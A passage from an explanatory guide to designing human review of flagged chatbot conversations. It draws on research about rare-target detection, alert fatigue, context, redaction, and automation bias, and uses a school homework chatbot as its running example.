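Rarity can also lead people to see cases that aren't there. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge a series of items, then made one kind less common. People began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

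The third experiment most resembles reviewing conversations. Scientific American reports that the researchers wrote hundreds of mock research proposals, ranging from ethical to unethical, and had independent raters check them. As the unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject innocuous ones. A chatbot reviewer might start to treat rude messages as harassment after the team bans the worst accounts. The team's count of confirmed harassment would then stay the same even though real harassment had fallen.

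Whether people become stricter or more lenient about what counts as a target when targets are rare seems to depend partly on feedback. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) tested this with a letter search in which targets appeared in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who learned after each answer whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 people who received no feedback raised more false alarms, but their misses did not reliably change. Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger shift towards missing targets in studies that gave feedback after every answer. One explanation is that feedback confirms how rare targets are, while people without it suspect they are missing some.

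Reviewers seldom learn whether they were right to dismiss a conversation, which might make them more likely to flag too much than to miss real problems. But radiologists often work without immediate feedback too, and in the experiment by Evans and colleagues they missed more cancers when cancer was rare. A team can't predict which way its reviewers' standards will move, so it should check for both errors, for example by adding cases with known answers to the queue.

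### Cutting the number of alerts

Field reports support sending fewer and better alerts, but there is little evidence from controlled trials. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of hospital alerts and found mostly negative effects in 30 of them. In some hospitals, staff ignored the alarms or switched them off. These studies are better evidence that poor alerts cause harm than that removing them helps.

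Better ranking can reduce how many false alarms people have to read. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this on eight sets of security alerts. They scored each alert by its severity, how many other alerts had hit the same machine or user, how many different rules those alerts came from, how rare the alert was, and whether it recurred on a regular schedule. The combined score placed a real alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone and 50% for random order. Security teams that use similar methods have reported large gains, such as a rise in the share of real alerts from 7% to 33%. The experiment included no human analysts, so it doesn't show whether better ranking reduces their fatigue.

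The recommendation to merge repeats is based on Ancker and colleagues' observational data, but they did not test it. Merging takes little effort, and it loses little information if the merged case still shows how many flags it contains and which detectors raised them. The security scores are based on the idea that a harmless misconfiguration tends to trigger one rule many times, while an attack triggers several different rules. Similarly, three detectors flagging one account in an evening should probably count for more than one keyword rule flagging it three times.

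A cap on interrupting alerts is also only a recommendation. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses described their own behaviour at one point in time, and busier wards could explain the difference.

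If the example team divides the week into fourteen 12-hour on-call shifts and sends a phone alert for all 276 filtered cases, the person on call would receive about 20 alerts a shift. Alerting only for the 16 cases of possible danger to life would reduce that to about one. Even then, a strict limit of three alerts a shift would hold back at least one alert every two or three weeks if alerts arrive independently, and that alert could be a goodbye message. The team should send alerts above the limit to a second person instead of silencing them, and afterwards check why there were so many.

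Hospitals have tried removing alerts that rarely lead to action. After a children's hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to a before-and-after study by Simpao and colleagues. The drop may not mean that pharmacists paid more attention to the remaining alerts. If a hospital removed half of its alerts, all of them ones that pharmacists had been overriding, the rate would fall from 93% to 86% even if pharmacists treated the rest exactly as before. The removal would still save them time.

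Before retiring a detector, a team should count the serious cases that only it finds. Suppose a keyword rule marks 600 of the example's 2,078 flagged conversations, and six of them are serious. If other detectors also mark four of the six, the rule adds only two serious cases. If it also adds 560 false alarms that no other detector raises, that is 280 false alarms for each extra serious case, far above the limit of 20. The team can stop the rule from sending conversations to the queue but keep it running in the background, so that its marks can still raise the score of a conversation that another detector has flagged.

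### Helping reviewers notice rare cases

Some of the more obvious remedies have failed in experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including making people respond more slowly, having two people search together, and mixing targets of different frequencies. Of the seven, only a short burst of trials with common targets and feedback helped people find rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

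In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 102 students, who searched for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one block where half contained a T or scattered through the session with a T in each. Both versions helped students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, and this time false alarms did not rise. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays. Practice cases about suicide may therefore do little to help a reviewer recognise mania.

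The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Nobody has shown that practising on old cases works with chatbot transcripts, but a session takes little time. At the usual pace, a reviewer gets through 12 cases in an hour, so three reviewers would use three of the 37 hours a week that the second-stage check leaves free. Half of the cases should be serious and cover every type the team worries about, and reviewers should see the agreed answer after each decision.

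Mixing case types might make the work less monotonous, but the experiments give no reason to expect that it helps people find rare cases. Mitroff and Biggs's results suggest that it could hurt, because reviewers may come to look mainly for the most common type. In the example, reading the 16 cases of possible danger to life separately, with one question in mind, is probably safer than mixing them with complaints about opening times. This is an inference from image searches, and no team has tested it on a review queue.

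Breaks are another reasonable recommendation with little direct evidence. Becker and colleagues suggest that test items could show when someone's performance has dropped and a break is due, but they did not test breaks. Ancker and colleagues found no workload effect, but they measured patients and visits per year, not hours without rest, so their result isn't evidence against breaks. A team could compare reviewers' accuracy on known-answer cases in the first and fourth hours of a shift.

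Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who missed a rare target often knew it was there but had already pressed the wrong button out of habit. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. A reviewer who has dismissed 20 cases in a row could easily make the same slip, so the software should let them reopen the last case.

### Whether fewer alerts hide real cases

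Cutting alerts will sometimes remove a real case, and a manager may not want to explain afterwards why the system dropped a warning. But keeping a warning in the queue helps only if someone acts on it. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that new software at the American retailer Target detected the malware behind a large theft of card data in 2013. Analysts in Bangalore noticed the alarm and told the company's security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action.

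In the running example, the second-stage check dismisses four serious cases, but reviewers would miss far more without it. If reviewers weigh misses and false alarms equally, the model above predicts that they will escalate about 8 of the 28 serious cases they have time to open without the check, and 53 of the 76 that remain with it. If they count a miss as 20 times worse than a false alarm, the figures are 23 and 74. Even if filtering made the remaining cases so hard to judge that d′ fell from 2 to 1, reviewers who weighed both mistakes equally would escalate 24, three times as many as without the check.

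The objection is stronger when a filter removes one type of case. Suppose four of the 80 serious conversations come from users with mania, and the second-stage check dismisses all four because the users sound cheerful. The check still keeps the other 76, which is the 95% assumed in the example, but reviewers see none of the mania cases. A team should measure how many cases a filter keeps for each type of problem before using it to shorten the queue.

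## The screen for a single conversation

With the second-stage check in place, the three reviewers in the example open 276 cases a week and spend five minutes on each. They will misread some cases if the screen shows only the flagged message, and they may skim if it opens at the top of a long transcript.

The table lists the parts of a case screen in the order a reviewer would normally use them. The times are invented and add up to the five-minute average.

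| Part of the screen | Error it helps to prevent | Seconds per use | Share of cases | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the flag | Looking for the wrong problem | 10 | All | 10 |
| Flagged passage | Overlooking the message in a long chat | 15 | All | 15 |
| Turns around it | Taking fiction or a quotation literally | 60 | All | 60 |
| Full transcript | Missing something said much earlier | 180 | Half | 90 |
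| Account's earlier history | Missing a pattern across conversations | 120 | One-third | 40 |
| Policy text | Deciding by personal taste or memory | 30 | Half | 15 |
| Decision form | Leaving a record nobody can use | 70 | All | 70 |

If the reviewers read every transcript in full, they would need another 6.9 hours a week, bringing the total to about 30 of their 60 hours. Without the second-stage check, reading every transcript in full would add 52 hours. A small team with a short queue can therefore use a screen designed for slower, more careful review than a social media platform can.

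### The reason for the flag and the flagged passage

The reason shown for a flag should name the detector, the problem it looks for and how much of the conversation it checked. A flag from a keyword rule that checked one message is weaker evidence of self-harm than a flag from a language model that checked all 40 turns. A reviewer who doesn't know that a detector looks for fraud might dismiss the case because nobody seems to be in danger.

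A reviewer should read the context even when the detector has already processed it, because the detector may not use it as a person would. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared how people and language models label replies in online discussions. People who saw only the replies were 2.48 times as likely to call a reply toxic when it answered a toxic comment as when it answered a civil one. For people who also saw the earlier comment, the ratio was 3.36. For three language models, including the earlier comment lowered the ratio, in one case from 1.70 to 0.98.

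The screen should also mark the passage that caused the flag. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested this in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 short posts. The moderators saw a third of the posts with nothing added, a third with the rule the post might break, and a third with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target or the insult. They took 18.14 seconds per post on average. Labelled highlights saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, without changing accuracy, while showing the rule affected neither speed nor accuracy.

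That saving matters to a platform with millions of posts, but for the example team it would be about six minutes a week. It might be larger in a long conversation, where finding the passage takes more time. People wrote the highlights in the experiment, and these were better than software could produce at the time. The researchers made 20% of the cases wrong on purpose, by including harmless posts or attaching a wrong explanation.

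In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), Ramírez, Baez and colleagues asked online workers to classify research abstracts and product reviews, and varied how many of the texts had useful passages highlighted. Highlighting reduced the effort of classifying a text but did not make workers more accurate, and poor highlights could make them less accurate. In chat review, the likely danger is that the reviewer reads only the highlighted sentence.

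Jumping straight to the flagged turn saves scrolling but may have the same effect. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), raters who received context saw the earlier comment first, then had to click a button after a short delay to reveal the comment they were judging. The researchers did not compare this order with the opposite one. A reasonable compromise is to open the conversation three or four turns before the flag, with the highlighted passage visible further down and a button to go to the start.

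### The turns around the flag

Suppose a pupil sends this message to a school's homework chatbot: "Duncan is staying at ours tonight. He won't wake up tomorrow." Automatic review may well flag it. Khan Academy's *Why was my conversation with Khanmigo flagged?* lists violence, threats and references to harm among the things that may be flagged automatically in conversations with its tutoring chatbot. A reviewer who saw only those two sentences might phone the pupil's home.

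The flagged message is turn 7. In turn 5, the pupil asked for help putting *Macbeth* into modern English, and in turn 6 the bot suggested starting with Macbeth's plan to murder King Duncan. In turn 9, the pupil asked whether "ours" sounded too informal for a Scottish lord. A reviewer who sees these turns can dismiss the case in less than a minute.

Suppose the second-stage check sends another conversation from the same evening. In turn 11, the pupil writes that they will not be around after Saturday, and when the bot asks whether the family is moving, the pupil says no. In turn 41, the highlighted passage, the pupil asks for help with a short note giving a bicycle to a younger brother. Together, these messages may be a goodbye, and the reviewer should escalate the case at once. A screen limited to a few turns around the highlight would leave out turn 11 and show only the note and some turns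 about spelling, so the bicycle would look like a birthday present.

Several experiments have measured how often context changes a judgement, all of them with comments on social media or discussion pages:

| Study | Context shown | Yes-or-no labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 250 Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and discussion title | 5.2% |
| Xenos and colleagues, 10,000 news-site comments | Previous comment | 5.3% |
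| Anuchitanukul and colleagues, tweets | One to five earlier tweets | 12% |

At these rates, context would change between 14 and 33 of the example team's decisions each week. The real number is probably higher, because the two studies sampled comments at random. Most of those comments were obviously harmless with or without context, while a flagged queue contains many more doubtful messages. People also write stories, rehearse arguments and play roles with chatbots, often over dozens of turns.

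Context usually makes a message look less serious, but sometimes it makes it look more serious. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), when raters saw the previous comment, the share who called a comment toxic fell in 24.3% of cases and rose in 9.6%. An earlier experiment in *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite pattern, as nine comments became toxic in context and four became harmless. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, 34% of the comments that raters called hateful in context had looked neutral without it. A team that checks context only to clear innocent users would miss cases like the bicycle note.

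Context can also mislead people. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examined tweets that the same group of people had labelled twice, first without context and then, three months later, with the preceding tweets. One of the researchers read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed. Context had been needed in 55% of them and had probably led people to the wrong label in 10%. The rest were earlier mistakes or messages too unclear to settle. These percentages rest on one person's reading, but they suggest that a friendly conversation can make a reviewer too forgiving of one alarming message.

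A longer excerpt helps only if people read it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed online workers more of the preceding comments, the workers tended to ignore them. The researchers fixed this by showing only the previous comment and the discussion title, and asking whether the previous comment was less toxic than the one being rated, more toxic or equally toxic. A chatbot team could add a similar question to its form, such as "What was the user doing before the flagged message?" Reviewers can answer it in a few seconds, but will struggle to if they have read only the highlight.

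### The full transcript and the account's history

Reviewers also need the earlier turns to judge the bot's answers. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gave a chatbot real conversations, once in full and once with only the user's final message, and had an automated judge compare the answers. An estimated 44.7% differed materially, give or take about 11 percentage points. The judge attributed 26.7% of the differences to a changed recommendation or conclusion. A reviewer who pastes only a user's last question into the bot to see what went wrong may therefore get a different answer from the one the user received.

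Scoring each exchange separately has a similar weakness. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes an AI judge that rated each reply based only on that reply and the message before it. The average of these ratings closely tracked the score for the whole conversation, but the method could not measure how earlier turns changed the meaning of an exchange. In the bicycle conversation, most exchanges would score well, and the reply that helped write the note would look kind.

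When an answer is bad, the reviewer may also need to see how the bot produced it. Developers call the full record of one answer a trace, and it may include the documents the bot retrieved and the tools it used. hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025), a practitioner's guide, recommends keeping these details in collapsed sections that the reviewer can open. It also suggests showing information such as the software version beside the trace. These details can help explain a wrong opening time, which may come from an outdated web page, but someone reading a possible goodbye message doesn't need a list of database searches.

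The account's earlier conversations help when the problem is a pattern, as with the person who asks for thousands of product reviews. They can also show whether a vague remark about not being around is new. But opening them takes about two minutes and exposes conversations that no detector flagged. It may also bias the reviewer, who could read an ambiguous message less charitably after seeing three old warnings. No experiment has tested for this bias with chat logs, so the cautious design is to keep the history closed until the reviewer has read the current conversation and can say what they are looking for in the earlier ones.

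### The policy text and the decision form

The screen should show two or three lines of policy on the type of problem flagged, with the full policy one click away. In a small team, a reviewer may see one case of possible mania a week, among dozens of complaints about wrong answers, and forget what the team agreed to do. Most professional moderators seem to pay little attention to policy text beside a case. After the experiment at Snapchat, 80% of the moderators told Calabrese and colleagues that they looked at the rule only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it, but these moderators already knew their policy.

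The decision form should ask about the user and the bot separately. Here is how a reviewer might complete it for the two school cases:

| Field | *Macbeth* conversation | Bicycle conversation |
|---|---|---|
| What the user did | Schoolwork about a play | Possibly said goodbye |
| What the bot did | Answered well | Helped with the note and ignored turns 11 and 13 |
| Evidence | Turns 5 to 9 | Turns 11, 13 and 41 |
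| Decision | Dismiss | Escalate now |
| Reason | Fiction | Possible danger to life |

With a single field for "violation" or "no violation", the reviewer of the bicycle conversation would probably record the danger and forget the bot's failure. A team could also make the opposite mistake and warn a user for something offensive the bot wrote unprompted.

Splitting a question across screens can change the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 online workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, each using one of five screen layouts. When both labels were on one screen, workers called 51.6% of tweets offensive and 26.8% hateful. When each label had its own screen, they called about 59% offensive and 28 to 30% hateful, depending on which label came first. Workers who judged all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive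 language called the most tweets hateful, at 33.5%.

The researchers had no correct answers to compare these with, so nobody knows which layout was best. The results may have differed because people put less thought into a second label when they can skip it. A chatbot team should require answers to both the question about the user and the question about the bot, and record the date of any change to the form. In the experiment, moving from one screen to two raised the number of tweets labelled offensive by about 14%, and a manager who saw a similar rise in a monthly report might think users had become ruder.

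A "cannot tell" option prevents guesses from being recorded as decisions, but reviewers may rarely choose it. Xenos and colleagues offered raters an "unsure" label, and only 71 of the 10,000 comments got it from at least one rater. The option is more useful if the form then asks what the reviewer is missing (an earlier conversation, knowledge of the language, a masked detail or specialist knowledge), because each calls for a different next step. A case of possible danger to life should go straight to a second person, because its 30-minute limit keeps running while the first reviewer is unsure.

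Reviewers should choose a reason for dismissal from a short list, with room for a note. Fiction, quotation, figure of speech, study and detector error would cover many false alarms. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), two experienced annotators checked 26 chatbot replies that an AI judge had assessed for rule-breaking, and dismissed some of its violations because the information was generic or fictional. The annotators agreed with each other more than with the judge (0.73 against 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If 80 of the example's 200 weekly false alarms turned out to be fiction, the team would know what to change in its second-stage check.

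Only practitioner advice supports keyboard shortcuts and progress markers. The guide from hamel.dev recommends both, to make review faster and encourage people to finish, though its writer says he rarely builds every feature into one tool. If shortcuts saved five seconds a case, the example team would gain 23 minutes a week. A marker such as "12 of 40" shows reviewers how much is left, but it could also tempt a tired reviewer to rush the last few cases. Dismissing a complaint about opening times should take one keystroke, but dismissing a possible goodbye message should need a second one to confirm.

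### Tools a small team can get

Most available tools do one of two jobs. Some help trust-and-safety teams act on content and accounts, and others help developers judge an AI system's answers. A chatbot team needs some of each:

| Tool | Main job | What it gives the reviewer | What the team has to arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coop | Decisions about reported content and accounts | The report, the content, its author, the policies and a choice of actions | A format for chat transcripts, and separate fields for user and bot |
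| Osprey | Automated rules and open-ended investigation | A way to explore activity beyond one case | A screen for deciding individual cases |
| MLflow review queues | Judging AI answers | The input, the output, the full trace and the team's own questions | User logins, warnings, bans and escalation |
| PostHog Trace Reviews | Judging AI answers | Traces in a queue, with reusable scores and written reasons | Warnings, bans and escalation |

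Coop and Osprey are free, open-source tools from ROOST, a nonprofit that builds trust-and-safety software. Coop is closer to the case screen described here. According to ROOST's *Coop User Guide*, a team chooses which fields of each item its reviewers see, and the case page adds other content from the same user, internal comments and the policy. An early version gave reviewers the oldest task in a queue first, so a team using it would need a separate queue for each level of severity. By default, Coop also links each decision to one policy, which makes it awkward to record a user's fraud and the bot's bad answer together. *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, an episode of the Off Protocol podcast, says that the social network Bluesky uses Coop and that version 1.0 needs less memory. A team can host Coop itself or pay another company to run it.

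Osprey began at the chat platform Discord, which donated it to ROOST. Columbia SIPA describes it as a tool for investigation and incident response. It would be useful when a reviewer has confirmed one scam account and wants to find 30 more. A team of three with 276 cases a week could probably manage without it at first.

MLflow, a widely used open-source toolkit for AI developers, includes a review queue feature that MLflow's *Review Queues* labels experimental. Teams write their own questions, which can be pass-or-fail, multiple choice, numeric or free text, so they can easily set up separate fields for the user and the bot. Kafrouni's *Review Queues* adds that rules can send the queue traces that an automated grader was unsure about. Two limits matter for safety work. The first reviewer to finish a trace clears it for everyone, so double review needs a second queue. On a server without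 logins, MLflow attributes every review to one default user, so there is no record of who made each decision.

PostHog's *Trace Reviews* covers similar material and recommends manual review for finding kinds of failure that automated checks don't yet test for. In MLflow, "decline" is for traces that someone added by mistake, and in Coop, a job the reviewer skips stays in the queue. Neither option means "cannot tell", so the team should add that answer itself.

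### Personal details on the screen

Cox's September 2026 report on Project Lily, published on the news site 404 Media, also describes what OpenAI's contractors see as they rate ChatGPT's replies. They sometimes see whole conversations, but not usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't know people are reading them.

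Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that reviewers can see, above the prompt, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used it for and where they may live. OpenAI uses a model named Privacy Filter to remove personal information, but warns on the model's page that it can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after publication.

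Anthropic told 404 Media that it also reviews chats from users who have switched on a setting, after removing account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Constantin also cites a 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. A school covered by EU law therefore can't use redaction as a reason not to tell pupils and parents about human review.

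Project Lily's contractors did not need to identify anyone. As the summary above the prompt showed, masking a message achieves little if another panel displays the same details. Any team should redact the whole screen, including the account history, file names and any AI-written summary.

Automatic masking will still miss some identifying details. Suppose a filter catches 98% of them and each conversation contains five. If the misses are independent, at least one detail will get through in about 10% of conversations, or roughly 26 of the example's 276 cases each week. In a small school, even perfect masking offers limited anonymity, because a teacher may recognise a pupil from mentions of a bicycle and a younger brother.

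Redaction can also remove details the reviewer needs. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, can detect names, addresses, account numbers and private dates, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. If such a filter masked the name in the *Macbeth* conversation, the reviewer would read that "[name]" is staying tonight and won't wake up tomorrow. If it also masked "Macbeth" in the earlier turns, the reviewer would lose the evidence that this is a play, and a harmless conversation would look like a threat against a real guest. In the bicycle conversation, masking "Saturday" would hide how soon the pupil might be in danger.

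Better placeholders solve part of this problem. "[Person 1]" and "[Person 2]" show who is who, and "[date, two days away]" keeps the urgency clear. The filter can leave the names of well-known characters unmasked, though it will sometimes confuse characters with real people. For everything else, the reviewer needs a way to unmask the text.

A workable rule is to mask personal details by default and let the reviewer reveal them one at a time after choosing a reason, such as "meaning unclear", "urgent danger" or "needed for escalation". If reviewers did this in a quarter of cases, for ten seconds each time, it would take the example team under 12 minutes a week. When someone's life may be in danger, one click should reveal everything needed to find the person, without a colleague's approval, and the reviewer can explain the choice afterwards.

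A reviewer's access should depend on their job. Someone checking bad answers rarely needs the user's name or account history, while the person who phones a parent needs both. Coop's roles are a useful model, since an external moderator can review cases but can't see past decisions, ordinary moderators see only the queues they have permission for, and only certain roles can open child-safety cases. Databricks' hosted version of MLflow separates permission to create a queue from permission to answer its questions.

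The system should also log who opened each conversation, when, and what they unmasked. A log of decisions isn't enough, because a reviewer could look up a neighbour or an ex-partner and close the page without deciding anything. Someone outside the review team should check a few entries every month against the assigned cases. For a team of three reviewers, this person might be the head teacher or a trustee.

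Finally, each case needs a deletion date. A team might delete its copy of a dismissed conversation after 30 days and keep one that led to a ban until the appeal period ends. It should also know what each deletion removes. In MLflow, for example, deleting a queue leaves the reviewers' answers in place, and any downloaded spreadsheet has to be deleted separately.

A legal demand can override these dates. During its dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI said it would keep limited user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, solely to meet legal obligations. A smaller organisation can restrict access in the same way by moving such records out of the review system, so that reviewers can't browse conversations that would otherwise have been deleted.

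## AI suggestions shown to the reviewer

The second-stage check assesses every case before it reaches the three reviewers, so the screen could show them its conclusion, or some of the material behind it. The table shows five kinds of help for the bicycle conversation, the pupil's possible goodbye, with invented output from a model that has misread it:

| Kind of help | What the reviewer sees | How it can mislead |
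|---|---|---|
| Highlighted evidence | Turn 41, the note | The reviewer doesn't look for turn 11, the remark about Saturday |
| Summary | "The pupil wants a note to go with a birthday present" | It invents the birthday and leaves out turn 11 |
| Arguments on both sides | "May be a goodbye" and "Ordinary gift, cheerful tone" | A weak argument looks as good as a strong one |
| Proposed verdict | "Harmless" | The reviewer accepts it and skims the rest |
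| Confidence score | "85% confident" | The reviewer takes it for a measured error rate |

A summary is hard to check because nothing on the screen shows what it omits. Sumers and colleagues found a 4% failure rate for Anthropic's summaries, and at that rate about 11 of the 276 cases each week would have a poor summary. Written explanations can also sound convincing without support. Gao and colleagues at Pinterest use AI-written explanations only to train their model, after a separate check that can repair or drop them. The live system produces only a score.

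### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion, even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first opinion or number one sees, from either a machine or a colleague. A reviewer who reads "harmless" before opening the bicycle conversation could be influenced by both.

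In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard risk categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
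|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product may be wrong less often or in more obvious ways. The table compares results with right and wrong suggestions but has none for reading without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. Still, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

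A smaller study of brain scans found that experience protected readers more against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. A small chatbot team can't count on that protection, since a reviewer with years of experience reviewing fraud may have seen only a few cases of mania.

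A more accurate model can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI assistant read CVs less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It also cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which people gave too little weight to correct AI advice. A team therefore has to watch for reviewers relying on suggestions too much or too little.

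### Whether people or the model do better alone

The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

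The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination outperformed people by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better alone, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface for different tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People scored 81% at classifying birds, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the advice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a chatbot reviewer would.

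Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the new one. The findings on dividing tasks and on explanations are correlations across very different experiments.

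Whether the model or the reviewer judges better probably varies by type of case. A model can compare 40 turns without the lapses in attention that a bored reviewer might have, while a teacher may know that the pupil's class is rehearsing *Macbeth*, which could explain violent lines in a flagged chat. A chatbot team needs to measure this on its own cases.

### Evidence or a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what to show people on the cases where an AI is least reliable. They asked online workers to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. A fact-checking model had already searched the web, picked out quotations, written its reasoning and given a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of workers saw this material in one of nine ways or got no help.

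Showing workers search results and quotations, without the model's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident. These workers scored 79.3% when the model's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the model was right but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

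In a later round, when many of the workers had more practice, unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing workers everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. Reviewers who read chatbot logs every week are probably more like these practised workers.

Showing arguments on both sides has had mixed results. DeepMind's version showed people a full case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate", and they did no better or worse than without help. The text was twice as long as in any other version, so people may have ignored it.

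An experiment closer to moderation found a large benefit. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to find illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law each one broke. One group saw a single law suggested by the AI, with a short reason. Another saw AI arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. Each person with AI help saw two illegal posts, and the researchers made the AI wrong on one of them.

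| | Single suggestion | Arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

At face value, people give more correct answers with arguments on both sides than with a single suggestion when the AI is wrong on more than about one case in seven. Below that error rate, the single suggestion does better, although its advantage when the AI was right could be chance. The arguments didn't lead people to write better reasons for their reports or to choose milder penalties. The participants were ordinary users choosing a legal category, so the results may not apply to trained reviewers judging whether someone is in danger.

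The safest display for a chatbot team is probably a short list of quoted turns, each linked to its place in the transcript. In the bicycle conversation, those would be turns 11, 13 and 41. An accurate quotation can still mislead, so the team should also prompt the model for turns that support the opposite conclusion. This design limits the damage from a bad suggestion, but it can't reveal a turn the model overlooked.

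### Judging first

Another way to reduce anchoring is to have the reviewer record a decision before seeing the AI's view. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and could change their answers.

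| | AI's view first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| AI-marked findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

The extra step added no measurable time, but reading times varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate delay. The accuracy differences are also small and uncertain. If they are real, judging first gives more correct answers only when the AI is wrong on more than a third of cases. On findings that needed urgent care, the order hardly changed how often radiologists agreed with the AI.

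Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. They changed about 5% of the answers where they had disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate overall. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises other research showing the same trade-off. Seeing the AI's answer first makes people faster and more confident but more likely to follow its errors, while experts who judge first make too little use of good advice.

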